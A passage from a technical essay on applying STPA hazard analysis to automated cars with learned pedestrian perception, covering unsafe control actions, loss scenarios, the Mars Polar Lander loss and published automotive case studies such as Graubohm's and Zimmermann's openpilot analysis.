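| Not given | UCA-1: The driving system does not give the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The driving system gives a hard brake command when the lane ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind. | H-2 |
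| Given | UCA-3: The driving system gives too weak a brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. | H-1 |
| Wrong time or order | UCA-4: The driving system gives the brake command too late, when the person in the lane is already nearer than the stopping distance. | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-5: The driving system stops giving the brake command too soon, while the car is still moving towards the person. | H-1 |
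| Wrong duration | UCA-6: The driving system keeps giving the brake command too long, after the person has left and the lane is clear. | H-3 |

A well-formed UCA has a controller, a type, a control action and a context, followed by a link to the hazard. In UCA-1, these are "the driving system", "does not give", "the brake command" and "when a person is in the lane ahead", with a link to H-1. The context is essential because no control action is unsafe in every situation. Engineers would not include an action such as braking in the design if it were always unsafe.

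Leveson and Thomas state that the four UCA types are provably complete. Thomas illustrates this with a timeline showing the interval a safe command occupies, with UCAs marking where the command would start or end too early or too late. But analysts can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. Graubohm and colleagues derived 14 UCAs from two kinds of dangerous behaviour: failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane, and swerving out of the lane towards one nearby. They warn that if analysts forget a behaviour, they also miss every UCA that would cause it. The table above covers only braking, so it omits the UCAs that would cause swerving.

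### What belongs in the context

The context clause is the first place in an STPA where analysts write down particular conditions of the world. It has to give the true condition, whatever the controller's process model contains. The lane-change study by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues correctly states the UCA as requesting a lane change while there is no gap in the target lane, and lists the system's incorrect belief that there is a gap separately, as a cause. In the braking example, it would be a mistake to write "does not give the brake command when it has classified the person as background", because that would restrict the UCA to one cause before anyone had looked for others.

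UCA-4 shows how the surroundings can change which actions are safe. The stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes take hold and $a$ the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs about 16 m. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs about 28 m. A brake command given 20 m from the person is therefore in time on the dry road and too late on the wet one, so the state of the road belongs in the context.

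UCA-1 does not mention dusk because failing to brake for a person is just as dangerous at noon. Leveson and Thomas allow any relevant environmental condition in the context, but adding "at dusk" could suggest that the same failure is acceptable in daylight. Low light may change what the network detects, so it is a possible cause of the UCA and belongs in the loss scenarios of step four.

So step three of the analysis includes only the environmental conditions that change what the car should do. Conditions that only make perception harder come in later, and most of the assumptions built into a trained network concern these conditions.

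### Three places for the network

The control structure above treats the driving system as one box. To look for causes, analysts have to break that box into parts and decide where the learned perception component goes. They have at least three options, and each leads them to ask different questions.

**As a sensor in the feedback path.** Cruising Chauffeur has a "Sense" part that gathers information, a "Plan" part that makes decisions and an "Act" part that carries them out. Analysts who place the network in a part like "Sense" treat it as a sensor and the planner as the controller. They will ask whether the network reported the person, and whether the report was late or inaccurate. Leveson and Thomas's list of sensor problems includes unanticipated conditions in the sensor's environment, which could prompt someone to think of dusk. But in STPA only controllers have process models. A trained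 detector, unlike a wheel-speed sensor, depends on regularities in how pedestrians look, and analysts who treat it as a sensor have no particular reason to ask what those regularities are.

The network can sit in the control structure as a controller that supplies an object list. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, propose analysing a vision subsystem as its own control loop, which takes in light from the surroundings and outputs information about objects. Analysts can then write an unsafe control action for the subsystem, such as "perception does not report a person when a person is in the lane". They can also treat the network as having a process model and ask what that model contains about people at dusk.

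The drawback is that the analysis leaves out the rest of the car. In the example from Nouri and colleagues, the control structure shrinks from eight elements to two. A supplier with only those two cannot tell whether the lidar would have detected the person anyway. The supplier also starts from the carmaker's requirements instead of from losses and hazards. If those requirements do not mention lighting, the supplier has little reason to consider dusk.

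Nouri and colleagues showed both versions to 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry, without saying which was standard STPA. Eleven recommended the smaller loop for a supplier. This is evidence that the smaller loop suits how companies work, since 12 of the 14 said that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details. The interviews did not test whether it finds more hazards.

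Strictly speaking, an object list is not a control action. Leveson and Thomas associate control with goals and authority, and a detector has no authority over the planner. They add that confusing control with feedback usually has little effect on the results, because analysts who miss a problem under one heading will find it under the other in step four. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) narrows the difference by applying the four UCA types to feedback as well. Analysts should therefore find the unreported person whether they draw the network as a controller or as a source of feedback, but drawing it as a controller makes them more likely to ask why it missed the person.

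Learned perception can be part of an end-to-end driving network, in which engineers train the whole chain from sensor data to driving output together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic designs, which are a single model, from modular ones. Modular designs keep separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but engineers still train the modules jointly. According to the paper, traditional STPA treats the whole end-to-end system as one black-box controller, which hides the interactions between its modules.

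If analysts draw the network as one box, the diagram has no arrow for an object list, so they cannot ask whether the person was on it. But they may ask what in the scene causes the car to brake, which the other drawings make easy to miss. Suppose a network trained on recorded driving has learned to brake mainly when the car in front brakes. It might stop for pedestrians in most traffic but drive on when a pedestrian is the only thing on the road ahead. An analyst concerned only with detection would probably not consider this failure.

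In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) study an emergency braking system whose controller is a learned network that chooses the braking action itself. One of their UCAs is that the component "does not provide the correct action signal", which they note ordinary STPA finds easily. This UCA does not specify when braking would be correct, so an analyst would have to add a context, such as "when a person is in the lane ahead", before anyone could use it as a requirement.

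### The designs in use in 2026

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the most detailed public description of a current driverless system, presents a hybrid that does not exactly match any of the three drawings. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a set of objects and also embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry information between parts of a network and that people cannot read directly. A vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A decoder uses the output of both the encoder and the vision-language model to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. Training signals pass through the model end to end, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories.

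Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the same arrangement and reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the vision-language part similar to what Tesla and Wayve describe in their own systems. These comparisons rest on the companies' own descriptions, which are much less detailed than an STPA would need.

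An accurate control structure diagram of Waymo's design needs two arrows from the encoder to the decoder, one for objects and one for embeddings. The car could slow down for a person who is missing from the objects because the embeddings still influence the decoder. A person could also be included in the objects but not affect the trajectory enough. Analysts who draw only an object list would miss both cases.

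The checking layer needs its own box in the control structure because it can reject what the decoder proposes. Waymo explains that readable outputs such as objects make safety validation possible while the car is driving, but does not state whether the layer's feedback comes from an independent source. If the layer depends on the same encoder as the decoder, both could fail when that encoder misses a person.

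### Why the unsafe control actions stay the same

The six UCAs in the table apply to all of these designs, because each describes a command to the brakes and a condition on the road, and the designs differ only in what happens before the command. The controller named in a UCA may be a planner or an end-to-end network, but failing to brake for a person in the lane leads to H-1 either way. Drawing perception as a controller adds UCAs about the object list.

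For the same reason, these UCAs contain no information about training. UCA-1 would be the same if a programmer had written the detector by hand, or if engineers retrained the network on a million images taken at dusk. Qi et al. and Kou et al. write UCAs about development, such as leaving high-contrast tunnel entrances out of the training scenes, but they first have to add control loops for training to the diagram.

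Analysts can restate UCA-1 as a constraint on the controller: the driving system must give the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. Engineers can test a finished car against this constraint. But it covers every person, in any light and any clothing, while the training data include only some of them, and the analysts finish step three without a list of those missing from the data.

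## How loss scenarios bring an environmental assumption to light

Analysts consider poor light and unusual clothing in step four of an STPA, when they explain how an unsafe control action could occur. In the dusk example, they have to explain UCA-1, in which the driving system does not give the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. For years analysts had little guidance on writing loss scenarios. Thomas (2014), in *Developing systematic procedures to identify causal factors in systems theoretic process analysis*, noted that the search for causes had received less attention than the search for unsafe control actions, and he has since developed a stricter procedure.

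### The causes in the 2018 handbook

Leveson and Thomas sort the causes into four groups, according to where in the control loop they arise:

- *Unsafe controller behaviour.* The controller may break down, its control algorithm (the rule by which it chooses actions) may be wrong, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may be false.
- *Inadequate feedback.* Information may be missing, late or wrong. It may also be correct but misleading, like a wheel-speed reading of zero when the wheels have locked and the aircraft is still sliding.
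- *Faults in the control path.* The command may get lost or arrive late, or the actuator may respond badly or obey a conflicting command.
- *Faults in the controlled process.* The process receives the command but does not respond as intended, for example because hydraulic pressure is low.

Their worked example is an airliner whose automatic brakes do not come on after landing. The analysts start from this unsafe control action and work backwards. The brake controller might not brake because its process model shows the aircraft still in the air, and the model might show this because no touchdown signal has arrived. Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave the scenario unfinished here and add a note asking why the signal is missing, since nobody can prevent inadequate feedback without knowing its cause. The finished version gives several causes, one of which is that the wheels skim over the water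 on a wet runway and turn too slowly to indicate a landing.

That reason assumes that a runway always grips the wheels of a landing aircraft well enough to spin them. This is an environmental assumption, although the handbook does not phrase it as one. The handbook also describes a real accident in which the assumption failed because the runway was very wet. The software used wheel speed as one sign of landing, so it kept the crew from using reverse thrust to slow down, and the aircraft overran the runway.

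A wet runway also appears among the faults in the controlled process, where the brakes are applied but the aircraft does not slow down. The false assumption there is about friction, so a better touchdown sensor would not help. One condition can therefore break two separate assumptions, and an analyst who only listed "wet runway" could easily miss this. Leveson and Thomas call listing single factors the most common mistake in this step, and by that standard "dusk" alone is not a loss scenario.

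They also warn against stopping at "flawed process model", because that phrase gives designers nothing to fix. They say their own guidance on causes is almost certainly incomplete and should not be used as a checklist.

### Thomas's four classes

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds to users' complaint that writing scenarios "feels ad-hoc" compared with the fixed form of an unsafe control action. In his version, analysts write a few broad scenarios in set wording instead of searching backwards from the unsafe control action. They look for solutions, refine the scenarios with design details, and then look for more specific solutions.

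Analysts derive the broad scenarios by treating the controller as a box with inputs and outputs. They fix the output at the unsafe control action, suppose that one input correctly indicated the true situation, and ask why the controller would decide as it did. If the input did not indicate the true situation, they look for the cause in the feedback. Finally, they suppose that the controller acted safely and ask how the result could still be the same as if it had acted unsafely. For UCA-1, this gives four classes of scenario.

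| Class | High-level scenario for UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The driving system does not give the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. Its input correctly indicates that a person is there. |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | A person is in the lane ahead. The input to the driving system does not adequately indicate this. |
| 3. Unsafe control path | The driving system gives the brake command when a person is in the lane ahead. The brakes do not receive it. |
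| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The brakes receive the command when a person is in the lane ahead. The car does not slow down enough. |

For any one input, these classes cover every case, because the input was either adequate or inadequate, and a safe command either reached the brakes or did not. Thomas suggests that the formal structure could support mathematical proofs of coverage. Such a proof would show that every cause belongs somewhere in the table, but analysts could still fail to think of some causes.

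The early search for solutions can leave environmental assumptions undiscovered. In the tutorial version of the procedure, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), analysts refine a scenario if they have not already found a solution. For the unsafe-feedback scenario in the table, an obvious solution is to add a lidar check that stops the car for anything solid in the lane. This could save the person regardless of why the camera network missed them. But a team that stops there does not learn what the network depends on, and the lidar adds its own assumptions.

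Thomas's classes have since become part of how STPA is taught. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025) uses them as its example of the improvements the standard expects practitioners to follow, and STAMP Workshop (2026) applied them to a running software service.

### Mars Polar Lander

Thomas's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The spacecraft disappeared during its landing on 3 December 1999. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the findings of a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traces what the software would have done. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. Below 40 m, a recorded touchdown on any leg would shut down the engines.

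The legs unfolded much higher up, at about 1,500 m, and their movement produced false signals. A false signal always spans two readings if it lasts at least 20 milliseconds, and may do so, depending on timing, if it lasts between 10 and 20. In two tests on a sister craft in a vacuum chamber, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so the software would have recorded a touchdown both times. The software never cleared that record, so it would have shut down the engines at 40 m. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, estimates that the craft would then have hit the ground at about 22 m/s instead of the planned 2.4 m/s. Casani, who chaired the board, called the evidence compelling but pointed out that no flight data exist to rule out other causes.

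Thomas reaches the vibration in four moves:

1. The unsafe-feedback scenario says that the lander is in the air and that the touchdown feedback does not indicate this.
2. Suppose that nothing has failed. The sensor then did what its specification says.
3. According to the specification, the sensor signals touchdown when vibration exceeds some threshold X, so the vibration must have exceeded X.
4. Ask the experts what could shake the legs that hard in the air.

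The experts might answer that the legs shake when they unfold or when the parachute opens. The environmental assumption behind the design can now be stated in a testable form: *while the lander is in the air, no leg sensor signals touchdown for 10 milliseconds or longer*. The leg tests show that this assumption is false.

According to JPL's account, the vibration had died away by the time the lander reached 40 m, and the sensors were reading correctly again. The software would have shut down the engines because its process model still held the old touchdown indication. The case therefore belongs under unsafe feedback when the legs unfolded, but under unsafe controller behaviour at shutdown. Thomas derives different repairs from the two scenarios. The feedback scenario leads to a filter for brief signals or a second source of information, such as the radar altimeter. The controller scenario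 leads to a requirement that the software must not cut the thrusters without an active landing indication. The real software lacked this requirement. Engineers on the next lander corrected the logic by adding one line that reset the stored value.

The common claim that every part of the lander worked within its specification is true of the software only because that specification was incomplete. A system requirement prohibited the use of sensor data until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a figure later changed to 40 m. The engineers left this requirement out when they wrote the software requirements, and the software violated it.

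### What the trials show

Mars Polar Lander is an easy case for any method, because everyone who analyses it now knows how it ended. Thomas lists 14 applications of the formal procedure to live projects between 2016 and 2024, in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars, communications and online software. He reports that all 14 identified critical scenarios and causes that people had overlooked. These included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification, and flaws in automated cars, both those that needed a supervising driver and those that did not.

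The advantages Thomas observed include a more directed search, less repetition, clearer reasons for each scenario and results that depend less on who does the analysis. The procedure also has more rules, so it takes longer to teach and learn. Whether the analysis itself takes longer was unclear to him, and in some cases it took less time.

These reports are encouraging, but they come from Thomas, who designed the procedure. His presentation gives no counts and no comparison with a team that spent the same additional time on the older procedure. Analysts usually find something new when they examine a complex system a second time, so 14 successes out of 14 are weaker evidence than they seem. Thomas also does not say whether any of the flaws in the automated cars involved a trained network.

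### Four scenarios at dusk

The table above gives only the high-level scenarios for UCA-1. To refine them, the analysts need a cause for each. In this example, they have drawn the network as a sensor, so the planner is the controller and its input is the list of objects. The causes and numbers below are invented, but a real analysis would contain entries of this kind.

In an **unsafe controller behaviour** scenario, the object list correctly shows the person, but the planner does not brake. Engineers gave the planner a rule that people in the road move aside when a car approaches, so that the car would not brake for everyone who steps off the kerb. Most people do move, but a tow-truck operator bent over a winch may not. The car needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, so the assumption is that *anyone standing in the lane leaves it before the car is 16 m away*. One recording of a person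 still in the lane at that distance would disprove it.

**Unsafe feedback.** The person is wearing a dark coat and standing in front of a dark shopfront, and the object list does not include them. The camera works, and the network is the one the engineers approved. Its training images show people by day and under street lamps at night, but very few people in the half hour before the lamps come on. Perhaps the network depends on a difference in brightness between people and their background. One way to measure this is the contrast

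$$C=\frac{|L_p-L_b|}{L_b}$$

where $L_p$ is the brightness of the person and $L_b$ that of the background. The assumption might then be: *everyone in the lane has a contrast of at least 0.2*. If the shopfront has a brightness of 1.0 and the coat 0.9, in whatever unit, the contrast is 0.1 and the sentence is false.

**Unsafe control path.** The driving system gives the brake command, but a separate unit blocks it. To prevent rear-end collisions, this unit holds back hard braking when another vehicle is less than 20 m behind. In poor light, it judges the distance from the apparent gap between the other vehicle's headlamps, assuming the real gap is 1.3 m. A lorry 30 m behind with headlamps 2 m apart therefore seems to be $30\times1.3/2=19.5$ m away. The assumption is that *no vehicle on these streets has headlamps more than 1.3 m apart*, which anyone can refute by measuring the lorry's headlamp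 gap.

**Unsafe process behaviour.** The brakes receive the command 20 m from the person, which would be early enough on a dry road. But wet leaves cover the street and halve the deceleration from 8 to 4 m/s². After the delay of 0.3 s, the car has slightly less than 16 m left in which to brake, and it reaches the person at

$$\sqrt{13.9^2-2\times4\times15.8}\approx8.1\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 29 km/h. The assumption is: *every road in the ODD allows the car to decelerate at 8 m/s²*. One braking test on wet leaves would refute it. Analysts may already have met this problem in step three.

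Only the unsafe-feedback scenario concerns learned perception. A review of the camera network alone would miss the bent-over operator, the lorry and the leaves.

Testing the assumption in the unsafe-feedback scenario would also establish less than testing the others. Engineers wrote the rule about people moving aside and the figure of 1.3 m, so they know that the car relies on both, and finding a lorry with wider headlamps exposes a flaw. Finding a person with a contrast of 0.1 refutes only a statement about the street, because the network may still detect that person. The analysts also need a statement about the network, such as *the detector finds people with a contrast below 0.2 as often as it finds other people at the same distance*. Engineers could test this by changing only the contrast while keeping the person, place and distance the same. If detection does not change, the network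 does not rely on the assumption that the analysts named.

### The same missed person in another class

If the analysts instead draw the network as part of the controller, the driving system's input is the camera image. If someone looking at the recorded image can see the person in the dark coat, the input was adequate. The scenario then changes from unsafe feedback to unsafe controller behaviour, even though the car and the street are the same.

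| Where the network is in the diagram | Input to the controller | Class of the missed person |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor for the planner | Object list without the person | Unsafe feedback |
| A controller that supplies the object list | Camera image showing the person | Unsafe controller behaviour for the network, unsafe feedback for the planner |
| Part of an end-to-end driving network | Camera image showing the person | Unsafe controller behaviour |

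If nobody can find the person in the image, perhaps because image noise has hidden them, the scenario stays under unsafe feedback in every row. The boundary is less clear than it was for the lander, whose touchdown signal was either on or off, because whether an image "correctly indicates" a person at dusk can depend on who is looking and for how long.

The class determines which prompts the analysts work through. For unsafe feedback, Thomas lists common causes such as information that is missing from the design, delayed, inaccurate, corrupted or too much for the controller to handle. These are good prompts for finding a network that runs too slowly. "Inaccurate" is the closest match to the dark coat example, but it does not lead analysts to ask what the network looks for in a person.

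Thomas provides a generic controller model for unsafe controller behaviour, with six parts that could each explain a bad decision. The model might produce these entries when applied to a driving system with its own perception network.

| Part of the controller | A possible reason for not braking at dusk |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The design makes the driving system responsible for people on crossings and pavements, and leaves people working in the road to the remote operations centre. |
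| Control algorithm | The driving system brakes only after detecting a person in three consecutive images, and at dusk the detection comes and goes. |
| Process model | The process model contains an empty lane. |
| Interpretation of inputs | The network treats a dark shape against a dark wall as part of the wall. |
| Current state or mode | The camera is still using its daytime exposure, because the night setting comes on at a fixed hour. |
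| Other inputs | The map shows no crossing here, and the planner gives less weight to people away from crossings. |

Several of these entries contain environmental assumptions unrelated to contrast. The exposure setting, for example, assumes that darkness falls at the same hour all year. The process-model entry is only a starting point. Thomas says that identifying a false process model is usually not enough, and he gives further prompts for how it might have become false. The controller may have started from a wrong default, never updated the model, updated it too late or from misleading feedback, or kept an old value for too long, as the lander's software did.

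The prompt about interpretation is the most useful one for learned perception. Thomas gives a template from real projects, in which the controller treats some feedback as an indicator of something else and so underestimates an important quantity. A learned dependency has the same form, so an analyst who fills in the template for a pedestrian detector has to write down an image feature and what the network infers from it.

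Under Thomas's stopping rule, analysts refine a controller scenario only as far as the controller's boundary, and they cover the sources of any bad input in the feedback scenarios. If the network lies outside that boundary, they stop at the object list before they reach the prompt about interpretation. Teams that draw the network as a sensor would therefore benefit from applying the controller prompts to it anyway. Scenario counts for each class are also comparable between two analyses only if both teams drew the network in the same place.

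### Where the analyst's own knowledge takes over

Much of the procedure needs little knowledge of the system. A program could write out the four high-level scenarios from UCA-1, and Thomas lists the automation of some parts of step four as an advantage. The instruction to consider causes with and without a failure is equally mechanical. After that, he says, a simple way to refine a scenario is to ask the subject-matter experts, which took less than 15 minutes in one real project. He states that the answers to "why" may come from these experts and that the framework is meant to help the analyst ask the right questions.

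With Mars Polar Lander, the sensor's specification connected its output to its input, so analysts using the method could reason from "touchdown" back to "vibration above X" without knowing anything about landing legs. After that, they needed someone who knew what could make a leg vibrate while the lander was still in the air.

That knowledge existed at the time, since according to JPL a leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensor. The flaw came to light after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and saw the engines shut down anyway. If someone had asked the sensor engineer in 1997 what could produce a touchdown signal in the air, he could probably have answered from a test record.

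In the dusk example, the analysts need outside knowledge one step earlier. They can establish mechanically that a person is in the lane, that the object list omits that person and that nothing has failed. To continue as Thomas does, they would have to reason from the empty list back to the kind of image that produces it, but a trained detector has no specification of which images do. "Low contrast" was a guess based on the analyst's general knowledge of cameras and dusk. After that guess, the rest is easy again, since anyone can think of occasions when a person in the road has low contrast.

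The analysts can still consult experts to improve their guess. An engineer who manages the training data can tell them how many images show people at dusk, which would establish a data assumption. A lighting engineer can estimate the contrast of a dark coat, and a tow-truck operator can describe how people stand when they work beside a vehicle. But none of these experts can say from experience whether this network relies on contrast, and there is no record of whether it does unless someone has already run that test.

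## What published STPA analyses of automated driving found

Published analyses show what loss scenarios analysts wrote when no one had chosen the answer in advance, as someone inventing an example can. They also show whether any of those scenarios identified a condition in the outside world or a gap in the training data.

### One pedestrian hazard, 103 scenarios

Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig wanted to know whether STPA can find triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448. With support from Volkswagen, they analysed a driverless car at the concept stage. They applied the four steps of STPA to a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and added a fifth step to record what in the car's surroundings could set off each scenario.

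Of their 14 UCAs, they set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote human operator. For the other 12, they worked through the causes listed in the handbook, and they distinguished a pedestrian who had been in the lane for some time from one who had just stepped into it. This gave 103 loss scenarios, an average of between eight and nine per UCA. In one, the car estimates its own movement badly, so the motion controller gives no brake command and the car hits the pedestrian.

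They kept 55 of the 103 scenarios as relevant to ISO 21448. Most of the rest described failed control units or communication networks, which belong under ISO 26262. For the 55, they listed 18 triggering conditions and linked each to a scenario through a functional insufficiency. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because the perception system supplies wrong information. The triggering condition is a low sun, and the insufficiency is that the sun can dazzle the sensors and the chosen sensor technology may not cope with it.

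This is a clear case of STPA leading to an environmental assumption, that the sun never shines straight into the sensors when it matters. But the other conditions Graubohm and colleagues give as examples are rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle, all of which an optical engineer could have listed for a camera with no neural network behind it. ISO 21448 suggests much finer distinctions, such as sleet, hail, falling snow and accumulated snow. Graubohm and colleagues merged these because they were testing the procedure and did not need a full catalogue.

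The links between conditions and scenarios are also not very specific. Some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions, and some conditions applied to more than 40 of the 55 scenarios, so knowing the scenario does little to pick out those conditions. The scenarios probably show where in the car a problem arises much better than what in the world causes it.

Graubohm and colleagues make two criticisms of STPA that bear on learned perception. They found the instructions for step four so vague that an analyst who follows the literature may not end up with a list of triggering conditions. They also could not distinguish flaws in a control algorithm from flaws in a process model, because both had the same possible causes for the control units in their car. They suggest dropping the distinction to save effort.

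The suggestion to merge the two categories makes sense for a trained network, whose weights contain both its assumptions and how it acts on them. But the process model is the part of STPA that most directly prompts analysts to ask what a controller assumes about the road, so a team that merges the categories should keep that question.

### The examples in the standards

An annex of ISO 21448 includes an example of STPA, one of many methods the standard suggests for finding triggering conditions. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the example goes from unsafe control actions to "causal factors" without loss scenarios. These factors can be triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies or output insufficiencies (wrong outputs from one component), and the example does not label which is which. Graubohm and colleagues think leaving out the scenarios could severely limit the triggering conditions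 analysts find, because the analysts then consider only weaknesses they already know about. The standard prints only excerpts of the results, so they could not compare the example directly with their own analysis.

The annex also uses "hazardous behaviour" as another name for an unsafe control action. Graubohm and colleagues disagree, because they define hazardous behaviour as a movement of the vehicle that someone outside could observe, whereas most unsafe control actions are errors at an interface inside it. An analyst who equates the two terms may leave out "Perception does not report a person", a useful unsafe control action for a network, because nobody outside the vehicle can observe it.

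In February 2022, the engineering society SAE International published J3187, a set of recommended practices for using STPA on safety-critical vehicle systems. It covers the use of STPA for ISO 21448 and includes a case study of a low-speed automated vehicle. It mentions that writing loss scenarios resembles identifying triggering conditions, but Graubohm and colleagues note that it does not develop the point. A 2023 edition extended the recommendations to all industries. Engineers who rely on these two documents will therefore learn to consider environmental conditions in step four, but will get little help finding them.

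### Putting a trained network into the scenario

In 2022, Acar Celik and colleagues applied STPA to a learned pedestrian detector, giving the network a much more prominent place in the analysis. The programme of SAFECOMP (2022), a conference on computer safety, lists their affiliations as Bosch, BMW, Continental and two specialist safety and software organisations. Zimmermann (2022) explains their method and tries it on another system in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart.

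In the method of Acar Celik and colleagues, a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency of the network in a particular driving situation. The network then produces a wrong output, which leads to a loss scenario. They considered two kinds of scenario especially relevant, those in which the controller receives incorrect feedback from the component containing the network and those in which it receives no feedback when it needs it.

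Their taxonomy lists the reasons a network's output can be wrong. Zimmermann divides the causes of incorrect feedback between the two car standards. Functional insufficiencies that stem from "safety concerns", which are general weaknesses of neural networks such as brittleness, belong under ISO 21448. Implementation errors, such as a bug in the code that resizes camera images, belong under ISO 26262.

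*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) uses the same vocabulary and puts the safety concern first in the causal chain, as a possible source of the functional insufficiency. In the tow-truck case, the safety concern is that the training data do not represent everyone on the road, and the output insufficiency at the end of the chain is an object list that omits the operator. This improves on "inaccurate feedback" because it includes the training data in the causal account.

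Acar Celik and colleagues also proposed a way to derive metrics from loss scenarios. Analysts turn a scenario into a safety constraint, identify the safety concern that threatens the constraint, and choose a metric for that concern. In Zimmermann's example, the constraint is that a driving network must reliably recognise the vehicle ahead, even in bad weather. The concern is brittleness, meaning that small changes in the input can change the output a lot, and the metric would measure robustness. Each safety requirement then needs an acceptance criterion, such as a minimum length of test drive with a maximum number of failures of each type.

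A criterion of this sort can easily miss the condition that the scenario was about. Suppose engineers want to show that the detector fails to detect a person less than once per million kilometres, and they allow no misses during the test. If misses occur independently at a rate $r$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $L$ kilometres is $e^{-rL}$. To rule out a rate of $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence, they need

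$$L=\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}}\approx 3\ \text{million km}.$$

If the car meets a person in reflective clothing at night once every 100,000 km, the whole test contains about 30 such encounters. Even if the network detects all 30 people, its miss rate in that condition could still be almost 10%, since $1-0.05^{1/30}\approx0.095$. The engineers would have to stage such encounters, which they can do only if the loss scenario includes the clothing. A scenario described as "poor perception" leads to a general robustness score.

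Zimmermann likes that the method stays close to standards engineers already use, but calls it very theoretical because someone still has to implement the metrics in a separate step.

### Nineteen scenarios for openpilot

For her own case study, Zimmermann analysed openpilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. It runs on a camera-equipped device that owners fit to ordinary cars. Its software is open source, so an analyst can learn far more about it than about most commercial systems. She identified 32 unsafe control actions and wrote 19 loss scenarios.

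| Scenarios | What goes wrong | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | A circuit board, a cable, the interface to the car, or the brake, accelerator or steering unit does not work | The part has failed or is defective |
| 8–13 | The system alerts an attentive driver, does not alert an inattentive one, alerts too late, or stops the alert too early or too late | None |
| 14–16 | The planned acceleration is missing, late or ends too soon | A delay in the calculation, or a physical fault such as a broken cable |
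| 17–19 | The planned steering is missing, late or ends too soon | None |

None of the 19 scenarios includes an environmental condition or a cause in the training. The seven hardware scenarios are the kind a fault tree would have found. Most of the others restate the unsafe control action and its consequence without explaining why it would occur. In scenario 9, for example, the system does not alert an inattentive driver, and the car may then come too close to something. An analyst would naturally ask next what could make the network misjudge the driver's face. Zimmermann mentions elsewhere that openpilot accounts for whether the driver is wearing sunglasses, so her description of the system already included a plausible condition.

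The scenarios also leave out the network misreading the road. Eighteen of the UCAs concern braking, acceleration or steering commands that bring the car too close to another object, and the only cause the scenarios give for them is broken hardware. For the planner, the UCAs cover output that is missing, late or cut short, or that arrives while the driver is in control. They do not cover a plan that arrives on time but is wrong, which is the likely result when a network misses the car ahead.

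Zimmermann concludes that STPA recognises obvious, generic weaknesses of neural networks but is unsuitable for checking whether errors occur inside one. She lists six limits that an extended method would have to address:

1. Analysts must consider changes over time separately.
2. It is hard to estimate how often a loss scenario will occur without concrete data, such as the network's accuracy.
3. To examine a network in detail, analysts must take parts of the analysis down to the level of code, where single variables or data streams can be decisive.
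4. The errors a network can make depend on whether and how engineers trained it.
5. A network can cause so many loss scenarios that an analysis is probably incomplete.
6. It is difficult to derive constraints from single scenarios that cover everything the network has to do.

The second and fifth limits apply to any complex system, though a network makes them worse. The third may overstate what an analyst can learn from code. An analyst could read every line of openpilot and still not know what its network relies on, because that information is in the weights. The fourth describes the main gap in her own scenarios.

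One student's six-month project suggests that STPA does not require analysts to ask "why". An analyst can complete all four steps for a car driven by a neural network without writing down any assumptions about weather, light or training data. The project is much weaker evidence about the best that STPA can do, because an experienced team would surely have asked "why" more often.

### Requiring a condition in every scenario

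*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that would close this gap, at least in principle. The paper builds on Graubohm and colleagues' work but changes step four instead of adding a fifth step. The rule requires every loss scenario to name at least one triggering condition and at least one functional insufficiency, and none of the openpilot scenarios would meet it.

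Before the STPA begins, the analysts also draw a graph of the conditions under which the car should carry out each manoeuvre. They then apply keywords such as "not provided" to the manoeuvres and conditions to find behaviour that could be hazardous. This produces a list of relevant road features for the STPA, which analysts using the standard method have to supply themselves.

In one example, an automated shuttle picks up passengers at a bus stop in Braunschweig. If someone is waiting, the shuttle should keep its lane and stop. Instead, it leaves the lane, drives over the kerb and comes too close to the person. The triggering condition is snow covering the kerb. The functional insufficiency is the central control system's inadequate assumption about the road infrastructure.

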